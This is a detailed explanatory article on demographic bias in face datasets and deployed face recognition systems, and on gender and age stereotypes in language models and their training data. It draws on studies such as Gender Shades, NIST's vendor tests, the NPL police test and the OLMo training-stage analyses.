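System A scores higher overall on a test set with IJB-A's proportions, although it fails three times as often on darker-skinned women. If researchers rank systems by such averages, they will tend to keep designs that work well for the majority, whatever data the systems were trained on.

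Reporting each group's error separately solves this problem only if the groups are large enough. IJB-A has 22 darker-skinned women. If a system misjudged two of them, its measured error would be 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%.

The shortage is worse in face recognition, because a false match involves two people. LFW's standard test includes 3,000 randomly drawn pairs of different people. About 1.9% of the people in LFW are Black women, assuming that race and gender shares are similar among people and images and that Black people are equally common among the men and the women. The chance that a random pair consists of two Black women is about 1 in 2,800, so the test would contain about one such pair. A system could constantly mistake Black women for one another with almost no effect on its score. LFW's creators say on their website that the dataset is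 too small for strong conclusions about subgroups and was never meant for vetting commercial products. Companies, including Google and Facebook, nevertheless used it to test their systems' accuracy, according to UMass Amherst's *Facial Recognition*.

### Disputed labels

The figures for IJB-A and Adience are based on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. It sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never does. Buolamwini counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and acknowledged that the scale is skewed, since three of its six types can describe people seen as white, leaving three for everyone else. The descriptions are also a poor fit for people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes.

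The figure of 79.6% lighter-skinned people in IJB-A depends heavily on drawing the line between types III and IV. Type III accounts for 44% of the people in the dataset, and counting them as darker would lower the lighter-skinned share to 35.6%. That would be an odd way to use the scale, though, since type III includes many white people. The labels also come from photographs, in which lighting and camera settings can change how dark a person's skin looks. For the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a test set of politicians' portraits that Buolamwini assembled, using a labeller without training in the scale seemed acceptable because most of the people were near one end or the other. That reasoning doesn't apply to IJB-A, where 57% of the people are type III or IV.

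Skin type is more specific than race, since people of the same race can have very different skin and features. Race labels usually record how a stranger perceived someone. *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017), for example, crowdsourced age, gender and race labels for an extended version of LFW. People often find faces of other races harder to judge, so *Age, Gender and Fine-Grained Ethnicity Prediction Using Convolutional Neural Networks* used only East Asian annotators for a dataset of East Asian faces.

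Some of the official records in MORPH-II, a large database of photographs of people who had been arrested, are inconsistent. The database contains 13,617 people, but the counts for each race in *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018) add up to 13,658, so some people must be listed under more than one race. The database also has conflicting dates of birth for 1,779 people. About 65% of the people in MORPH-II are Black men, but LFW, which was compiled from news pages, contains very few. Face datasets can therefore be skewed in opposite directions depending on where their photographs come from.

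Gender labels are often guesses too. One set of labels for LFW came from a program that guesses gender from first names, and researchers then checked the images by eye three times. Other researchers have labeled faces with a gender classifier, which is risky because the classifier may make most of its mistakes on the groups that are already scarce. Almost all these counts use only two gender categories. Buolamwini called the categories "reductive" but kept them because the commercial classifiers she was testing used the same two.

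### FairFace, Diversity in Faces and consent

FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 images, was built to include similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The race labels rely on crowd workers' judgements, and the dataset was not balanced by age. It does not identify the people pictured, so it is suited to classifying faces but not to training a system to recognise individuals. Most of the images came from a public collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos, so the people shown from each group are mostly those whose pictures somebody uploaded to Flickr.

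IBM drew on the same Flickr collection for Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million images released in January 2019. IBM concentrated on measuring variety rather than including equal numbers of each race, and supplied figures for skin colour, the distances between facial features and the symmetry of each face. Two months later journalists reported that IBM had not asked the photographers or the people in the pictures for permission. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed others to reuse their work, but such a licence does not give the subject's consent to facial measurement. Residents of Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, sued IBM in 2020, and the company withdrew the dataset.

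The objection is particularly awkward for projects meant to help underrepresented groups, because scraping more pictures of people in these groups means taking them without asking. Consent has become a problem for face datasets in general. Of 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues examined, only four mentioned consent from the people shown, and the creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them, although copies of withdrawn datasets often still circulate.

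### What consent cost FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, tried to show that a varied dataset could be built with consent. Their Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants were paid, described their own ancestry, pronouns and skin tone, and can withdraw at any time. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry.

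FHIBE is approximately balanced by pronouns and, less closely, by skin colour, but not by age or region. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that younger people and those of African and Asian ancestry are overrepresented, while older people and those with lighter skin are underrepresented. Dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Erik Learned-Miller, one of LFW's creators, argues in the UMass Amherst article that no database can solve this problem, because each will barely cover some groups, such as Native Americans over 85 or children with Down's syndrome. FHIBE has no children because only adults could take part.

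Asking for consent also introduced new kinds of selection. Participants had to pass a short English test to show that they could understand the forms. Residents of mainland China and of four American states, including Illinois, could not take part. Sony's team then removed 3,848 images that they suspected did not show the person who submitted them, and the removals fell more heavily on older people, those with lighter skin, and those of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. The companies that recruited participants paid more for groups that were hard to find, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this well-intentioned practice contributed to the pattern by giving people a reason to pretend to belong to those groups.

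The pictures are also less varied than scraped ones, with people usually close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Existing systems did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets in many tasks, so error rates measured on FHIBE may be lower than those on less orderly photographs.

To build FHIBE, Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000 or so, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $10.75 per image, a collection the size of VGGFace2 would cost about $35 million before anyone checked or discarded a picture. FHIBE's terms also forbid using it to train systems, except for methods of detecting or reducing bias. It gives developers a better way to find out whom a system serves badly, but they still need another source of training images.

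## Tests of what language systems assume about women and jobs

In 2014 Amazon began building a program to read résumés and rate applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described the project for Reuters, drawing on five anonymous sources who knew it. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. One source said it also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

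Amazon edited the program to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The program also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

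No outsider has examined the program or the résumés, so the explanation that a mostly male sample caused the bias rests on what insiders told a reporter. A shortage of women is not always enough to produce such a penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and Amazon hired 10% of each. A program that learned to predict who got hired would have no basis for marking down the word "women's", because the word would be just as common among successful applicants as among the rest. If Amazon had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word would predict rejection, but the penalty would come from past hiring decisions, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of the model that rates job candidates. More applications from women would not remove it. If the program instead rewarded résumés for resembling the typical past applicant's, the shortage of women could cause the penalty by itself. Dastin's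 sources did not explain what the models treated as success, so nobody outside Amazon can tell which of these happened.

### Analogies, pronouns and the next word

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) directly tested the publicly available Google News word embedding, which Garg and colleagues later compared with employment. They used arithmetic to solve analogies. If a program takes the numbers for "king", subtracts those for "man" and adds those for "woman", the nearest remaining word is "queen". The same calculation starting from "computer programmer" gave "homemaker". The researchers also generated 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the same direction as "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers about each pair. At least half the workers judged 29 pairs stereotypical, such as nurse and surgeon, and 72 appropriate,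 such as queen and king.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual code for these analogies excludes any answer that already appears in the question. A program given "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" therefore cannot return "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the answer was "doctor", and the question about computer programmers likewise gave "computer programmer".

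Lifting the ban does not prove that the embedding is neutral, though. It also cut the program's accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program now repeated a word from the question, giving "king" as the female counterpart of "king". A program that nearly always repeats a word from the question would answer "doctor" whether or not the embedding contained a stereotype.

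The answers also depended on small choices of wording and vocabulary size. With the ban in place, "he" and "she" led from "doctor" to "nurse", but "man" and "woman" led to "gynecologist", which may reflect who the patients are. Bolukbasi and colleagues had kept only the 50,000 most common words, which excluded "gynecologist", so their formula gave "midwife" instead. Nissim and colleagues still accept that embeddings contain human biases. Their objection to analogies does not apply to simpler scores that measure how close an occupation is to words for men or women. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, such scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

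Embeddings are components of larger systems, and a bias in a component does not necessarily affect what the system does. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested programs on a practical task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their test, Winogender, has 720 sentences about 60 occupations, in versions that differ only in the pronoun. In one, a paramedic treats a passenger even though she (or he, or they) knew it was too late. The pronoun must refer to the paramedic in every version. But a program based on hand-written rules gave different answers for "he" and "she" in 68% of the pairs, an older statistical program in 28%, and a neural network in 13%.

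The programs' errors tended to follow the gender split of occupations in American labour statistics, and sometimes greatly exaggerated it. Women were about 39% of managers in those statistics and about 5% of the managers mentioned in a large body of text, but none of the three programs ever linked "she" to a manager.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of 388 occupations, and the lean towards men grew when the opening described the worker as competent. They measured this lean against an even split rather than the actual workforce, so the 83% does not show whether GPT-3 exaggerated the real division of labour.

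### Younger women in pictures and résumés

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied age because a person's age, unlike most stereotyped qualities, has a true value. The American census shows no systematic age difference between working women and working men. Yet they found that women were consistently younger than men in almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from sites such as YouTube, Flickr and Wikipedia. The material included LFW and Adience, the face datasets described earlier.

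Part of this gap reflects the real ages of celebrities. In pictures from IMDb, a film database that lists celebrities' ages, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The entertainment industry favours young women, so the pictures misrepresent celebrities much less than they misrepresent workers in general. But Google's images of ordinary occupations also showed women as younger than men. Guilbeault and colleagues could compare these images only with census data for whole industries, because the census does not publish age and sex together for each occupation. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, while Google's images showed the men as older.

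Nine language models had the same tendency. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the researchers scored 3,495 kinds of person, from interns to chairmen, for how closely each was associated with men and with old age. The two scores had a very strong correlation of 0.87, meaning that the kinds of person more closely associated with men were usually also more closely associated with old age. The scores are not in years, so they can't be compared with census ages to measure the size of the error.

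In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, in its GPT-4o mini version, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés out of 100. Scores rose with age, and the rise was about 0.04 points a year greater for men, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, although young women scored higher than young men. Because ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written itself, and the careers in them differed, the test is better evidence of how it portrays women than of how it would rank real applicants.

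Since online media and ChatGPT err in the same direction, ChatGPT may well have learned the age gap from the web. But according to Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, companies' secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to find the exact source, and Guilbeault expects the causes to be complex.

### One sex per occupation

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four models for profiles of imaginary Americans in 41 occupations. The models were GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, some of which their makers have since retired. Each request was independent, so a model could not balance one profile against the next. The researchers put the total at over 1.5 million profiles, although the numbers they give per occupation (10,000 from three models and 1,000 from DeepSeek) add up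 to about 1.27 million.

The models usually gave everyone in an occupation the same sex. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same sex, as did 99% of GPT-4's and 89% of Gemini's. Real occupations are much more mixed. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority sex was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those a mostly male job became mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs, for instance, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs the models produced. They are 15% of engineers in the workforce but 78% of Gemini's.

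It is less clear whether the models produced too many women overall. The study's text describes women as modestly overrepresented on average, but its combined regression puts them 6.1 percentage points below their real share in a middling occupation. Separate regressions put women above that share for three models and below it for Gemini, the model with the most reversals. An average over such lopsided results depends heavily on the statistical method, so the uniformity within occupations is the more reliable finding.

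A model's output can be uniform even if its training text is mixed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the more likely words. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to a word that makes a character a woman and 40% to one that makes the character a man. At a temperature of 1, 60% of the characters will be women. At 0.5, about 69% will be, and at 0.2, 88%. Training can similarly make likely words even more likely, by rewarding the single most expected answer. Van der Linden and colleagues used only each provider's default temperature, so they could not separate these effects.

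The models also mostly removed the pay gap. In the occupations with usable figures, the median gap in real earnings was $7,592 in men's favour. For three of the models, the median gap was zero because they typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries.

### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

The companies behind those four models do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, along with copies of each model from different stages of training. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the first OLMo model with Dolma, the mostly English text it was trained on, which contains three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered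 male words for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 85%.

The researchers then collected about three million responses from three versions of the model. The base version was trained only to continue text. The share of women in its responses correlated strongly with the share in the corpus but was even lower in nearly every sector, by about 7 percentage points in architecture and engineering and 16 in farming, fishing and forestry. Some of that difference may come from the counting method, because the researchers counted words within sentences for the corpus, but for the model they classified whole responses and discarded any that mentioned both sexes.

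The Instruct version, which was trained further to answer questions helpfully, instead overrepresented women in most occupations. In architecture and engineering, its share of women was 51 percentage points higher than the corpus's. Yet in the example answers it learned to imitate during that further training, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male.

Another part of the further training, called preference tuning, may explain how male-leaning data can lead a model to mention more women. The developer shows the model pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and adjusts it to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Male words were more common in both sets, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the better answers and 20.4% in the worse ones. A count of the whole dataset would show the male lean but not this difference. Because the model learns from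 the contrast, it may have learned that good answers mention more women than bad ones.

Thaler and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. They also had to use different prompts, because a base model needs an unfinished sentence to continue while an Instruct model responds better to a question, so some of the change may come from the prompts' wording. The close match between corpus and base model is also a correlation. Showing that the text caused the lean would require changing the text and training again, as researchers have done by fine-tuning models on books from different decades.

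### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested a newer model, OLMo 3, at four stages of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (which taught it to imitate example answers), preference tuning, and reinforcement learning (which rewarded it on tasks whose answers a program can check). At each stage, the researchers asked for short stories about a worker, giving the occupation and whether the person had been to university, but not the person's sex. A second program then classified the worker in each story as male, female or unstated. In a check on stories where the prompt had specified the sex, the program was right 90.5% of the time.

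Unlike the first OLMo, the base model already leaned towards women. For nearly all of 84 occupations, it made the worker a woman more often than in American labour statistics for 2025. The full comparison then used 9,600 stories about 15 of those occupations. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

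Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so tripling the odds does not triple the number of women. The table shows the three ratios applied to different starting points.

| Women in the base model's stories | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
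| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, but that comparison is the weakest because the prompt changed along with the training. The base model received an unfinished first-person text, while the later versions received an instruction. The last three stages shared the same prompts, so comparing them is fairer, but the differences between them are small and their margins of error overlap widely. For example, the true ratio after preference tuning could plausibly be anywhere from 1.65 to 4.65. The evidence that the finished model produces more women than the base model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that every stage contributed.

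The old ranking of jobs, from most female to most male, persisted throughout. Compared with an artist, a secretary had about eight times the odds of being a woman, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth of the odds. Women were generally overrepresented relative to the labour statistics, except in the heavily male trades. Later training seems to have added women across all jobs but done little to weaken the link between particular jobs and one sex.

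Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause of the shift in the 2.1 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, but most mentions of the occupations leaned male. The researchers conclude that neither pattern explains the shift.

That conclusion is fair for these two counts, but it doesn't rule out the fine-tuning data as the cause. The researchers labeled the occupations from the users' side of each exchange, whereas fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to produce the replies. Totals can also obscure the examples that matter most for this task. Suppose 2,000 of the 2.1 million examples asked for a story about an invented worker, and 80% of the replies made that worker a woman. Those examples would hardly affect the overall count of gendered words, but they could teach the model to make invented workers women when the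 prompt doesn't specify a gender. Testing this would require retraining the model with those examples removed or altered.

A higher share of women is also weak evidence of how the model describes them. When the prompt did specify the worker's sex, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories about men more varied by about one standard deviation, and those about women by about a quarter of one. After the two later stages, the stories about men were still measurably more varied than the base model's, but those about women were not.

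The two OLMo studies can't be combined to show that newer training text contains more women. Thaler and colleagues used short openings about a day at work, while Gadhia and colleagues asked for a life story and told the model to fill in details such as name and gender. The studies also detected gender in different ways, and Gadhia and colleagues did not count occupations in the text used to train OLMo 3's base model.

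Counting phrases in that text would also have limits, because people tend to mention what is unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", since writers seldom say that a nurse is a woman. A model that learns from wider context can still associate nurses with women, and a tally of the two phrases would then predict the wrong association.

### Equal shares, the workforce or the corpus

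How biased a model appears also depends on what the tester compares it with. Thaler and colleagues measured how far the average occupation was from an even split between men and women, and got 0.25 for both the Dolma corpus and the Instruct model. By that measure the two are equally biased, although the corpus leans towards men and the model towards women.

From their figures for architecture and engineering, women's share works out at about 12% for the base model and 70% for the Instruct model. The comparison with the workforce is approximate because it uses van der Linden and colleagues' figure of 15% for engineers.

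| Yardstick | Women's share | Base model (12%) | Instruct model (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 38 points too low | 20 points too high |
| Today's workforce | 15% | 3 points too low | 55 points too high |
| The corpus | 19% | 7 points too low | 51 points too high |

The base model nearly matches the actual mix of women and men in engineering, but it is the worse of the two if the goal is an even split. The corpus is the right comparison for checking whether training copied or exaggerated the sample, but a model could match its corpus perfectly and still repeat every distortion in it.

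A company that uses imaginary customers to stand in for real engineers needs a gender mix close to the workforce figures. Someone writing a careers leaflet may prefer equal numbers, for the same reason that an image search for "CEO" need not return only 5% women. Both van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues treat labour statistics as a reference point, not a target. The comparison is sometimes loose. Gadhia and colleagues had to compare entrepreneurs with a leftover category of managers, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on decades of text from many countries to reproduce the American workforce of 2025.

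None of these shares is a suitable standard for a system that judges real people. A hiring program could give its top score to equal numbers of men and women and still lower an applicant's score for having captained a women's chess club. To detect that, a tester needs pairs of résumés that are identical except for the signs of the applicant's sex, like Winogender's sentences, which differ only in the pronoun.

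## Audits of error rates in deployed face systems

An outsider can test a commercial face system without knowing how its developer built it. The auditor submits photographs with known answers and calculates the error rate for each group. An audit therefore measures what happens to people when the system is in use, which counting the faces in a dataset cannot do.

### Gender Shades and the parliamentarians

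In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so they assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist supplied the final skin-type labels. All three classifiers made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women:

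| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The commonly quoted contrast, 34.7% against 0.8%, pairs an IBM error rate with one from Face++. IBM's own gap was slightly wider because it misclassified only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

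IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% means 154 mistakes among 1,270 people. The product misclassified 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women, 38 of the 318 darker-skinned men, 21 of the 296 lighter-skinned women, and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people but accounted for 61% of the mistakes, which the overall accuracy figure of 88% does not show. On a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, the same subgroup error rates would average 5.1%, less than half the original figure.

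(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would be the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. The figures add up only if they are the share of each group's own faces that the classifier got wrong, which is how most readers understand them.)

Differences between countries' photographs clearly do not account for the whole gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which could have produced the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where one parliament had supplied consistent, high-resolution pictures of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The gap remained there, with Microsoft's classifier misjudging 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a true error rate of 10% for them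 would not be very surprising.

A simple shortage of darker faces in the training data doesn't explain Face++'s results, because it did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. It labelled 21.3% of all women as men, and only 0.7% of men as women. A classifier that labels doubtful faces male will produce this pattern, and moving its cut-off would reduce errors on women but increase errors on men. Face++ and Microsoft customers couldn't try this because the services returned only a label. None of the three companies described its training data in its documentation. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but they couldn't check this.

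### The follow-up audit and Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies on the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, although IBM's was still about 17%. Amazon's classifier misjudged the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, compared with overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%.

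Raji and Buolamwini attribute the improvement to public naming, which is plausible given how quickly the companies responded. But the two companies that had not been named are a weak comparison group, because nobody had measured their earlier versions, which might have been even worse. The audit also reused the same portraits, so it doesn't show how far the improvement extends to other kinds of pictures.

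Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training data, with attention to skin tone, gender and age. It had also revised the classifier, and it did not publish a version with only one of those changes, so the improvement is not proof that better data solved the problem.

Amazon disputed the new results. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, said that the audit could not support conclusions about police use because it had tested gender classification, which uses different technology and training data from face recognition. He also said that the researchers had tested an outdated version of the software. In Amazon's own test of face recognition, which used similar parliamentary portraits and a million other faces, the current version had made no false matches at the 99% confidence setting Amazon recommended for police.

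Buolamwini replied that a company selling one biased face product probably has others, and that all of them need checking. Wood was right that the two tasks are different. Buolamwini's reply is a good reason to test Amazon's recognition system, but it doesn't show what a test would find. Amazon's own test was also incomplete, because a recommended setting protects people only if the police use it.

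### NIST's study of false matches

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, was meanwhile testing face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, pictures from visa and immigration applications, and snapshots taken at border crossings. Most of the algorithms were commercial, but they were prototypes and may have differed from the versions on sale.

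False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, whose records gave country of birth but not race, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and African American and Asian people also had raised rates.

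Tests that use randomly drawn pairs, such as LFW's standard test, largely hide differences in error rates between demographic groups. Most random pairs are easy to tell apart, because a young woman and an old man, for example, rarely look alike. Grother and colleagues cite a Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing different people of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as random pairing.

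The rate of missed matches depended heavily on the photographs. In the mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment and lighting, Black people had the lowest rate. In the hurried border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The people and the time between photographs also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of photo quality. But it suggests that a developer could reduce some gaps with better cameras and lighting, without changing the training data.

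The algorithms differed widely, and Grother and colleagues declined to average them because a police force or airport normally uses just one. The more accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps between groups. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that many algorithms made more false matches for African American women in searches of an FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots. For a few algorithms, the researchers could detect no difference in false matches between groups, which suggests that such gaps are avoidable.

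NIST still updates its results as developers submit new algorithms. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the best performers had changed by September 2026, but that differences between demographic groups persisted in tests that compare one photograph with another.

### The clue from algorithms developed in China

Grother and colleagues found that a number of algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low rates of false matches for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This is the study's best clue about training data, because it shows that East Asian faces are not inherently hard for software to tell apart, at least in good photographs.

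O'Toole and colleagues had reported this pattern earlier in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asia into another. When they set both to allow very few false matches, each was more accurate on faces from its own region.

Training on more East Asian faces may explain why Chinese developers' algorithms produce fewer false matches for East Asians. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a proxy for its training data, and consider the finding potentially important for reducing the gaps. But they did not see any company's training data, and a developer in China also tests its product on local faces, fixes the mistakes local customers complain about, and chooses designs that work well there. Any of these practices could reduce false matches for East Asians even if two companies had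 trained on identical pictures. Separating these explanations requires training one design on different mixes of faces, as later experiments have done.

Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ in *Gender Shades* partly to see whether a Chinese company's gender classifier would do better on people from China. The study couldn't settle this because its photos were all of members of six African and European parliaments.

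### How the match threshold changes a gap

A face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and gives every pair of faces a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can usually set. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so if the system tends to give higher scores to pairs of different people in one group, that group will have more false matches.

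The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's equivalent of NIST, measured error rates for the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million pictures of people police have detained, and forces make around 25,000 face searches a month. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets. NPL searched for their faces in a gallery of about 180,000 police pictures with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

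In the next table, the second column gives the share of searches that found the right person when the volunteer was in the gallery. The other columns give the share that returned at least one wrong person when the volunteer was not in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person: Black women | Wrong person: Black men | Wrong person: white women | Wrong person: white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
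| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Searches for Black volunteers of both sexes returned a wrong person about 4 times as often as searches for white volunteers at a threshold of 0.70, 10 times as often at 0.75, and nearly 140 times as often at 0.80. Over the same range, the difference shrank from 39 percentage points to 21 and then to 5. Depending on the measure chosen, someone could truthfully say that raising the threshold made the disparity far worse or that it nearly removed it. The difference in percentage points better reflects how many people are at risk. The ratio of 140 is also very imprecise, because the white rate of 0.04% seems to come from a single volunteer's photographs.

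At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but its rate of missed matches now differed between groups. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. In this kind of search, a missed match rarely harms the person in the photograph, though the police can lose a lead.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reported that the software found the right person over 99% of the time at the police's operational setting. In NPL's results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches differ substantially between groups. The government said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

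Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which excerpts a newspaper investigation. Wilding and Boffey, who reported the investigation, describe this as successful lobbying to keep using a system that police knew was biased. The public learned of NPL's findings more than a year later. The data protection regulator heard about them only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it called the delay disappointing.

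Thresholds also can't be compared directly between different companies' software, since each company uses its own scale. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners accused Essex Police of choosing 0.6 for its live street cameras because NPL had found that setting fair in a different company's product. That product is NEC's, which London's Metropolitan Police use. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that an NPL scientist told members of Parliament that NEC's product began to show a bias against Black people at low thresholds, but that he did not believe the police used those settings. At 0.6, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. That overall rate is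 low, but ten false alerts are far too few to compare groups reliably.

### Who ends up on the list

When someone searches a gallery of police pictures, a false match puts a person in that gallery at risk. The software usually returns people of the same sex and ethnicity as the face in the search photograph, so whom police search for also affects who is wrongly listed as a match.

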